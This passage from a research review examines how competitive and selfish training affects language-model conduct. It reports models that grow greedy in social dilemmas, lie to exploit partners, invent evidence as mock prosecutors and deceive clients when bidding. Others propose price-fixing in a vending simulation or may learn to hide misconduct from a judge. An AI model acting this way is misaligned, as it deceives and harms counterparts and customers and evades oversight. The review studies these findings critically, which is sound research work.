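The agents' greed does not seem to come from knowing which round is last, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. The agents also gave future rounds enough weight to make lasting cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round counted 0.9 times as much as the one before it, well above the 0.5 at which permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation.

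### Lost joint reward

In Trust-and-Split, greed earns an agent 2.5 extra points per round, whether its partner cooperates or not, and lowers its partner's score by 25. The algorithm rewards the agent for its gain without accounting for the partner's loss. When both copies become greedy, each gains 2.5 points from its own greed and loses 25 from the other's, so its score falls from 50 to 27.5.

The greedy outcome in these experiments was a failure of joint optimisation rather than a trade-off between capability and alignment. Two cooperators earn more than two greedy agents and also treat each other better, so the greedy outcome is not on the Pareto frontier. The same algorithm reached the maximum joint reward in Trust-and-Split when Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent with the sum of both agents' points, although greedy agents could easily exploit the resulting cooperators.

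Whether a developer would notice the problem depends on where the model starts. In the prisoner's dilemma, falling rewards make the problem visible. In the harder games, rewards for Llama and Gemma rise and then level off, which looks like successful training unless someone has calculated how much a cooperating pair could earn.

The collapse of cooperation is surprising because the gain from greed was so small. In Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner reciprocates enough to outweigh the immediate loss. Here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2.5 and raises the partner's by 25, so it would only need to make the partner about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. Either the models reciprocated less than that, or they learned from the immediate gain from greed more easily than from the delayed gain from cooperation.

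### Cooperation from the same selfish reward

Selfish rewards don't always lead to defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each only for its own points. The agents were sequence models, far smaller than current language models, that work from the history of the game much as a language model works from earlier text.

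Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Under these conditions the agents learned to cooperate, whether the researchers trained them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or a new one of their own design. The agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, or when they were told at the start whom they were playing.

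Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a rather unfriendly process:

1. An agent that meets many unknown opponents learns to work out during the game how its opponent behaves, and to adjust.
2. Another learner can exploit this flexibility through extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping the larger share. A new agent trained against a frozen, flexible one learned to do exactly that.
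3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

An agent that is given its opponent's identity from the start does not need to develop this flexibility, which would explain why identifying the opponents removed the effect.

Variety among the learners also helped cooperation in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. Piche and colleagues tried a milder form of variety, having the current model play against earlier versions of itself. This made no noticeable difference to standard training, perhaps because earlier versions of one model are much more alike than strategies drawn at random. Random partners might have more effect on language models. But Weis and colleagues' result comes from small networks in one two-move game, and Piche and colleagues' largest trained model had only 8 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how a frontier model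 would respond.

### When skill has a real price

An agent can keep gaining from greed when its partner does not learn, unlike in self-play. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner. The Qwen model's reward kept rising while GPT-5 nano's fell.

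Some of this came from lying. The trained model sometimes misstated which hand beats which, claimed to have the winning hand and asked for the coins, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. If a greedy agent admits that it has the losing hand, both players ask for all ten coins and it gets five, worth 5 points to it. If it lies and its partner gives up the coins, it gets all ten, worth 10 points, and the partner's score falls from 50 to 0.

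Against a partner that always cooperates and believes every message, a greedy but honest agent earns an average of 52.5 points per round and a liar earns 55. No honest strategy can close this gap against this partner. The gap is under 5% of the liar's score, but the lies reduce the partner's earnings from 25 points per round to zero.

This trade-off depends on the partner believing a false claim that anyone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors can check. A partner that checked it would remove the advantage. Piche and colleagues also used their opponent-shaping method, Advantage Alignment, to produce a partner that answered cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed. When they instead trained an agent against this partner, held fixed, the agent learned to cooperate.

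They ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once because of its cost, with the model set to low reasoning effort. This is not enough to support their claim that even state-of-the-art closed models are exploitable. They also trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with public weights, again at low reasoning effort, and similar lies worked. In one example, the victim's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address the possibility that its partner was deceiving it.

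### Greedy play and misalignment

The prompt for Split No-Comm told each agent to "Maximize your total points over the whole game," so a greedy agent is trying to do what it was asked, even if self-play leaves it with fewer points than it could have had. Trust-and-Split allows bluffing, as poker does, so lying does not break its rules. The harm greed does to the other player is that another language model loses points. A person who asked an agent to win a board game would be unlikely to call it misaligned for trying to win.

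The result would be more worrying if the greedy behavior carried over to tasks where nobody had asked for it, such as dividing a shared budget or negotiating for a client who values a long relationship. Piche and colleagues tested their trained models only in the three games, so we can't tell from their results whether the models became more selfish in general or just learned how to play those games. Comparing the same model before and after training, on unrelated tasks and under instructions to be fair, would help to separate these possibilities.

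*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes similar tests on a model trained with a collective reward rather than the selfish one Piche and colleagues used. The developers tested a Mini version of the model at several points in training, using games on which they had not explicitly trained it. One was a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put towards a common benefit. Average contributions peaked at 81% after 100 training steps, fell to 31% by step 150, and had only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

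Other games gave steadier results. In a fishing game, the agents' requests stayed between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every point tested, and the fish stock never collapsed. In a scenario where a crew would run out of air unless some members left, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190.

A developer testing only the public goods game would have reached opposite conclusions at steps 100 and 150, and one testing only the fishing game would have seen no problem. Testing whether the effects of selfish training extend beyond the games used in training would require the same range of games and training stages.

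## Experiments in competition for customers, voters and contracts

Greedy agents in the social dilemmas took points from other agents, whereas sellers, candidates and bidders compete for an audience's approval and may mislead the same audience that rewards them. If the example of the two pitches holds more generally, training on that approval will reinforce embellishment. El and Zou tested this prediction with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

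### Training on an audience's choices

The models worked on three tasks. In the sales task, they wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, they wrote a short speech for a US congressional candidate based on the candidate's biography, and in the social media task, they wrote a post about a news article. The models had instructions to be persuasive but also to stay faithful to the source, so an invented claim violated the instructions as well as misleading the reader.

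Training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, reasoning privately before each one.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Each member commented on the two messages and chose one.
3. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. El and Zou discarded the other message.
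4. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version before the same kind of audience. A larger model, GPT-4o, then answered a yes-or-no question about each message, such as whether a sales pitch involved deceptive practices.

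This is a limited form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Only the winning message affected the update, whereas GRPO, which El and Zou leave to future work, would also have made the losing message less likely. The models learned from one batch of contests between their own messages rather than competing again after each update, and no rival adapted to them.

### Gains and misconduct in the same runs

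The table shows each model's gain alongside its misconduct. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of comparisons with its untrained version. Misconduct is measured as misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Method | Gain (points) | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
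| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
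| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 6.3% sales gain and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the paper's abstract reports together come from different runs. The Llama model that gained 6.26 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise occurred in the Llama model trained with text feedback, which gained 5.93 points.

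The abstract's election figures combine results from different models. The 4.9-point gain comes from a Llama run in which disinformation rose by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The abstract's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric come from a Qwen run with a gain of only 2.41 points. The social media figures, however, come from a single run. El and Zou repeat both mixed pairs in the summary on the 2026 website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

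Relative increases also make some small changes look large. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the number it marked as misrepresentation ranged from 7 to 11. El and Zou's error margins cover the variation between these repeated checks but not between training runs.

In the four sales runs, models that gained more in sales had smaller increases in misrepresentation, in both relative and absolute terms, which is the reverse of a trade-off. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales and had the largest increases in misrepresentation.

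The election results are more consistent. Disinformation rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in all four runs. Populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's speeches and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% of Llama's. To identify populist rhetoric, GPT-4o checked speeches for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which may be divisive but aren't necessarily false.

In social media, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular. The share of Llama's posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose, but only from 0.98% to 1.37%, or about four more posts in 1,024.

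El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and misconduct in 8 of 10 combinations of model and misconduct measure. Each correlation is based on at most three points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. The untrained model's gain and change in misconduct are both zero by definition. For Llama in sales, the three points give a correlation of 0.78, even though the trained version with the larger gain had the smaller rise in misconduct. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

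The misconduct measures are also rather narrow. A message counts as disinformation only if it contains numbers that are absent from the source. This test caught a post that gave 80 deaths for a bombing when the article reported at least 78, but it would miss an invented endorsement. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 messages per question, and the two agreed on 18 of 20 for four of the questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. Such small samples can't rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, which is as large as the misrepresentation rates.

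Changing the audience also changed the results. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country, instead of the original biographies, which included fictional characters. The average gains were similar or larger, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In two of the four social media runs, the models won more often while disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour both became rarer. Llama, for example, gained 5.10 points while its disinformation rate fell from 5.86% to 4.39%.

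### Where the gains came from

The increase in flagged misrepresentation can account for very little of Llama's higher win rate in sales. Under text feedback, the win rate rose by 5.93 percentage points, while the share of pitches flagged as misleading rose by 0.32 points. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would have added only 0.32 points to the win rate. By the same reasoning, disinformation accounts for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained in social media.

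El and Zou's results don't show whether the rest of the gain came from better writing or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. One trained model described a watch case as made of "high-quality materials", a claim that the product description did not support but that is hard to call false. Another said the case was silicone, which the description did not mention. If better writing explains most of the gain, a developer could remove the misleading pitches from the training data and lose little. If mild exaggeration explains most of it, the measurements understate the misconduct.

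The test with human readers has the same problem. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is close to the gain with the simulated audience. But at the rate GPT-4o found, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the test shows that people preferred the trained model's writing and gives almost no evidence of whether they rewarded false claims.

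The result is also less certain than it looks, because El and Zou treat all 925 answers as independent. This gives a z-score of 3.78, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. But about 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and one unusually good pitch could win over most of them. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the z-score would fall to about 1.8.

El and Zou also report no control that separates the audience's influence from the effects of fine-tuning. They could have trained the same models on an equal number of the models' own messages, chosen at random. If misconduct had risen just as much, the audience's choices would not be the cause. This could well have happened, because further training on any narrow task can weaken a model's existing behaviors, including following instructions to be truthful. Another control would have the audience rate each message by itself,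 to show whether competition matters or whether any reward for persuasion has the same effect.

### Persuasion without a rival

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to persuade one listener, with no competitor. It used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated a probability of convicting after each of the prosecutor's three speeches.

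The reward was the rise in that probability over the whole game, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Training used GRPO for 100 steps, so unlike El and Zou's models, these models kept producing new speeches and learning from the juror's reactions.

A stubborn juror began at a 10% probability of convicting, so the models could raise it by at most 90 percentage points. Before training, the smaller model raised it by 49 points and the larger one by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Invented evidence also rose, from about one claim per game to more than six. The models invented evidence more often when the juror was harder to persuade, doing so in nearly every game with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games with a neutral juror who began at 50%.

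Training can therefore increase dishonesty even without a rival. Competition could still make the problem worse, but measuring that effect would require training the same model on the same task with and without a rival, which neither study did.

The trained models also invented more claims when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks on which Wei and colleagues had not trained them. Both tasks still involve persuading someone, so the result doesn't show that the models became dishonest in general.

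Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find which tactics were associated with a higher final probability of conviction, controlling for case, model and prompt. Invented evidence, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics with the strongest associations. Logical argument also had a positive association, so the models had honest ways of earning reward. The measure of pressure includes phrases as mild as "I urge you to update your belief", so the count of invented claims is firmer evidence of misconduct.

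Some of the inventions may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was true. Later versions accepted more of them as true than earlier ones did, and all versions made more errors when asked in the role of prosecutor. If a model accepted its invented claim as true, it is less likely to have been lying deliberately, but the claim still misleads the juror.

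Additional training raised the models' accuracy at recognising false evidence to nearly 100%, but they used almost as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. This suggests that failing to recognise false evidence was not the main cause of these tactics.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change how an agent behaves without changing its weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has language models compete for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. The experiment tests which strategy a model chooses after seeing how a competition went. It isn't reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a tactic that the model never explicitly considered.

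The "Bidding Arena" has 50 scenarios, each with two bidders and one client. Each bidder knows what the client wants and has a private profile listing its true costs, skills and delivery times. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs $3,500 and 21 days, while the other needs $6,500 and 10 days. Neither can meet both requirements, but either can appear to by lying about one number.

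GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared the bidders' statements with their profiles. The contest ended when the client chose a winner, so a bidder could promise an impossible delivery date without having to deliver. In a real market, late deliveries, refunds and lost reputation would make some of these lies unprofitable.

After a five-round session, a bidder reviewed the session, explained why it had won or lost, and revised its instructions once. On the neutral path, the prompt let the bidder choose any strategy. On the honesty-guided path, the prompt told it not to lie because being caught would ruin its reputation. On the deception-guided path, the prompt encouraged deceptive tactics and put winning ahead of ethics.

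Ying and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions did not mention deception, the bidders told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised those instructions, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Most of the deception was therefore present from the start. The share of turns containing a falsehood increased more, by 12 to 20 percentage points. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

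The figures from before the revision have two serious problems. First, they match those from a separate test in which each bidder made only one proposal. With one turn per session, the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing one, but for GPT-5 the figures are 94% of sessions and 64% of turns. Second, the client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet no model won more than 10% of sessions as first bidder or 4% as second. Ying and colleagues explain neither discrepancy, so the size of the improvement is hard to trust.

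The comparison of neutral, honesty-guided and deception-guided revision used only three models and ten scenarios, and the instructions explicitly allowed lying. After neutral revision, 82% of Gemini's turns contained a falsehood. After honesty-guided revision, about 40% did, and Gemini won every contract. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, won 90% of contracts after deception-guided revision. These results don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that "deception wins".

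However, the honesty-guided bidders put more false claims into fewer turns than bidders on the neutral path did. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would have done.

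The next experiment tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario would work in nine others. Bidders that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine new scenarios on the deception-guided path, and Qwen won in six (67%) on the honesty-guided path. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers well and that honesty is fragile. However, the difference for Qwen was three scenarios out of nine, and its honesty-guided strategy still won at least three times as often as the unrevised ones.

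They also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary game theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. One bidder revising its instructions once can't establish this. A test would need a population of deceptive bidders, some honest newcomers, and many rounds of revision.

The bidders seemed to know that they were lying. After neutral revision, they admitted to every case of deception that the auditor found, whereas Wei and colleagues' models accepted some of their own fabrications as true. After deception-guided revision, Gemini and Qwen admitted to only about 70% of cases.

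One version let bidders question each other in front of the client, much as in AI safety via debate. The bidders still told falsehoods in at least 80% of sessions. A bidder couldn't see its rival's profile, so it could point out an inconsistency but couldn't prove that a stated price or deadline was false. The experiment therefore gives little insight into debates in which each side can check the other's evidence.

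Some models also drift further towards exaggeration than others without any training. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that seller models given identical instructions differed about tenfold in the number of unsupported claims in their product listings.

### What honesty costs

Wei and colleagues also tried to reduce misconduct while keeping their models persuasive. They added definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics to the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned tactics by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on honest speeches reduced these tactics further. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only for changing the juror's mind, and both quickly returned to the prohibited tactics. Their reasoning sometimes referred to the rules that their speeches then broke.

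Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of misaligned tactic used in a game. Since the juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9, using three types was enough to cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 steps with this penalty, both models used less than half as many misaligned tactics as before, and their persuasiveness rose by about 25%. Training without the penalty raised persuasiveness by 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one.

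The models became both more persuasive and better behaved than they had been at the start, so improving at the task did not require more misconduct. The penalty still made them less persuasive than training for persuasion alone, as the tax claim predicts. Part of that drop is not a real loss of capability, because training for persuasion alone also rewards convictions won by inventing evidence, which a court does not want.

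Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on honest speeches written by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, before applying the same penalty. Misaligned tactics fell by 72.1% in the smaller model and 60.5% in the larger one, while persuasiveness rose by 31.0% and 48.5%. The penalty alone had therefore not reached the Pareto frontier. Fine-tuning on the models' own honest speeches gave little lasting advantage, perhaps because those speeches contained no persuasive techniques that were new to the models.

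The penalty had two weaknesses. It counted each type of tactic only once per game, so after inventing one piece of evidence, a model could invent five more without a larger penalty. This may help explain why the penalty reduced distortions less than it reduced coercion. The same Qwen model also applied the penalty during training and counted misconduct afterwards, so some of the improvement could reflect misconduct that the trained model had learned to hide from this judge.

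A penalty for deception worked in a house-selling task too. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a seller try to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured deception by how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. This measure detects misleading hints and omissions as well as false statements, and it agreed with human judgements better than the four other measures they tried.

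The standard instruction-tuned version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.53 on the task and 0.49 on deception. Training a Llama model with PPO to reduce deception lowered the deception score to 0.11, but the task score was only 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, although the task score is about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations kept the task score at 0.52 and reduced deception to 0.25.

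The penalty for deception may not be what lowered PPO's task score. Abdulhai and colleagues also used KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled as good or bad. A model trained with KTO for task success alone scored 0.40 on the task and 0.44 on deception. Adding the goal of reducing deception gave scores of 0.41 and 0.29, so the added goal did not lower the task score in that comparison. Both models did worse on the task than the untrained Llama model, which scored 0.52, so the training method seems to have caused the loss. Abdulhai and colleagues report no PPO run that rewarded task success alone, so we can't tell how much of PPO's lower score came from the penalty for deception.

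## Comparisons across finished models

Researchers can also give many finished models the same task and check whether the more capable ones treat other agents worse. This involves no training, so it can include frontier models that outsiders can't train. But it can't show that training for capability caused any misconduct, because models from different developers also differ in size, data and safety training.

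Suppose every model loses half a point of alignment for each point of capability it gains in training. Model i then finishes with an alignment score of

$$A_i = S_i - 0.5\,C_i$$

where C is its capability and S is what its developer's safety training contributes. Three models with capabilities of 50, 60 and 70, and safety contributions of 100, 105 and 110, all finish with an alignment of 75. Capability and alignment look unrelated across the three models, although they conflicted in every training run. The opposite error is also possible. If the developer of the most capable model had simply neglected safety training, the comparison would suggest a conflict that no run contained.

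### Rival vending businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, run by Andon Labs, is a competitive form of the vending-machine simulations described earlier. Usually four agents sell to the same customers for a simulated year, and each is scored on its own profit. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out if it misses the fee ten days in a row. Agents can see each other's prices and stock, trade goods and money, and send private emails. Andon Labs instructs them to run a profitable business, without encouraging or forbidding deception or collusion.

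*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs. Thirteen models took part, but the capability tests cover only the 12 that had also run the business alone.

An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. A proposal counted even if nobody acted on it. Buying jointly from suppliers did not count, because the agents are too small to hurt a large supplier. Labelling had three steps:

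1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each email using a fixed codebook, without seeing which models had sent and received it.
2. The same model listed the email's checkable claims, such as prices, stock and past payments. Ordinary code compared these with the simulator's records, and a materially false claim made the email misaligned whatever its first label.
3. The model then read a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before the email, looking for an intention to deceive, manipulate or collude.

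By this method, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion. Repeating the whole process with a Google model and an OpenAI model as judge gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. The check against human judgement was limited, since one author labelled only 50 emails. Each judge flagged only four of the seven emails this author considered misaligned, so the true rate may be higher.

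Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 confirmed an intention to mislead in none of the 131 emails with false claims and a reasoning summary, but in 33 of the 87 other misaligned emails. Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases the agent had read those records within the previous simulated day. However, summaries can omit deceptive reasoning, and in 69 emails that had passed the first two steps, the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

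Capability may affect mistakes and deliberate misconduct differently. A more capable model might make fewer bookkeeping errors but propose more price-fixing, and a single misalignment rate would hide both changes. Explicit collusion made up an unusually large share of the misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Correlating capability with false claims and with collusion separately would be a better test than correlating it with the total.

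### What competition did to profits

The 12 models earned $3,076 on average when running the business alone and $1,447 when competing in the Arena (p = 0.021). Nine earned less in the Arena and three earned slightly more. The largest drops were among the developers' flagship models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell behind their solo results early, and the gap grew through the year. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as they had alone, or slightly better.

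Li and colleagues conclude that the most capable models lose the most from competition. This is partly because they have more to lose. A model that earns $8,000 alone can lose thousands when three rivals share its customers, while one that earns $300 can lose little. Li and colleagues also measure capability by solo profit, the same figure from which they calculate the loss. A model with lucky solo runs will therefore rank high and then show a large fall, even if competition affects every model equally. Measuring losses as a share of solo profit, and ranking the models on a separate set of solo runs, would give a fairer comparison.

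The fall in profits is also weak evidence about alignment. Ordinary price competition lowers sellers' profits and benefits customers, and Li and colleagues do not attribute the fall to misaligned emails. The fall does suggest that skill at running a business alone is a poor predictor of performance against rivals.

### Three tests of capability

Li and colleagues ran three tests of whether capability could explain the misconduct. In one, they compared emails between models from the same developer with emails between models from different developers. The odds of misalignment were 1.12 times as high for the same developer, which was not a significant difference. With the OpenAI judge's labels, the ratio was 1.71, which was significant, so they call the question unresolved. This comparison tests favouritism more than capability.

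A more direct test was whether stronger models direct misconduct at weaker ones. The gap in capability between sender and receiver had almost no association with misalignment (odds ratio 1.04, p = 0.91). The other two judges' labels gave odds ratios of 0.80 (interval 0.40 to 1.60) and 1.21 (interval 0.58 to 2.52), so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

The last test compared each model's rank by solo profit with its rate of misaligned emails. The rank correlation was −0.07 (p = 0.83), where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Twelve models are too few to establish that capability and misconduct are unrelated. With so few, only a correlation beyond about 0.58 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, and the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.53. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study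 of 12 models would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and about 47 models would be needed to detect it 80% of the time.

These tests leave out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest rate of misaligned emails, at 38.1%, but no solo run to rank. Including it would have moved the correlation to about −0.27 if it had ranked first by solo profit, or about 0.16 if it had ranked last. Rank 1 is the most profitable model, so a negative correlation means more misconduct among capable models. Neither correlation would be significant, but the estimate depends a good deal on this one model.

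The rates for individual models are noisy as well, because some models sent only 21 emails and others up to 469. They also depend on how the other agent behaved. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the other agent's previous five emails was misaligned. A model that happened to face dishonest rivals could therefore look worse than it would have against different ones.

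Results from single models don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the later Arena test, while TechRepublic reports that GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

### Other multi-agent comparisons

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) also found almost no correlation between capability and cooperation in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, though they tested only eight models. Ten copies of a model each held information the others needed, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. An agent lost nothing by sending information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between output and general capability was 0.08 (p = 0.84).

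A model's output can be low because it withholds help or because it plays poorly, so Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the best possible output when software answered every request truthfully, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. They conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly by withholding information. This is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, perhaps because there were too many for it to handle.

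A single correlation across all models can also hide opposite trends among developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 6.3% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

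In Li and colleagues' data, by contrast, misalignment varied much more among one developer's models than between developers. But the two measures are not equivalent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma and also leaned towards price-fixing proposals in the Arena, where sellers cooperate at customers' expense.

Wording can change a model's score too. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* that two models refused a secret tool described as unfair but accepted it under a neutral description. Consistent behaviour in one setting also may not reveal the rule behind it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when copies of one model play together, an agent that responds to the stakes can behave exactly like one that follows a fixed rule.

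### Skill and conduct in single agents

Two studies of single agents measured task skill and alignment separately. Neither is multi-agent, so they can't show how models treat rivals or partners.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, removed necessary details from the instructions for computer tasks and hid them as cues in places such as files that the agent would read while working. Beside each cue they put an irrelevant instruction, such as saving the computer's system version to a file. Their task alignment score multiplies how often an agent completes a task after seeing the cue by how often it ignores the irrelevant instruction. The completion rate counts only tasks the model could solve with full instructions, which reduces the influence of raw skill.

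| Model | Ordinary task score | Uses the cue | Ignores the irrelevant instruction | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally skilled but differed threefold in task alignment. In the published scores for all ten models that Mavali and colleagues tested, the correlation between task score and task alignment is 0.34. Without Opus 4.7 it is −0.30, so these data don't show whether the general trend is positive or negative. The misconduct was also mild, since the extra instructions were harmless and most agents still did the work the user wanted.

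Dai, He and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between capability and alignment in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made without full knowledge of the situation.) A simulated user made a vague request, and each of 14 models could ask questions before choosing among 15 versions of what the user might want. The study measured alignment by how highly a model ranked the intended version. Capability explained 43% of the variance between models on professional work and 50% on computer tasks, equivalent to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71. A component independent of capability explained another 39% in each area. In shopping, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% at the task itself, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

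Working out what a user wants is partly a skill, which may be why capability matters more in this study. A model can fail Dai and colleagues' test by asking poor questions, even if it has no tendency to deceive or harm anyone. Refusing to fix prices doesn't require the same skill, so the result is weak evidence that more capable models would behave better towards rivals.

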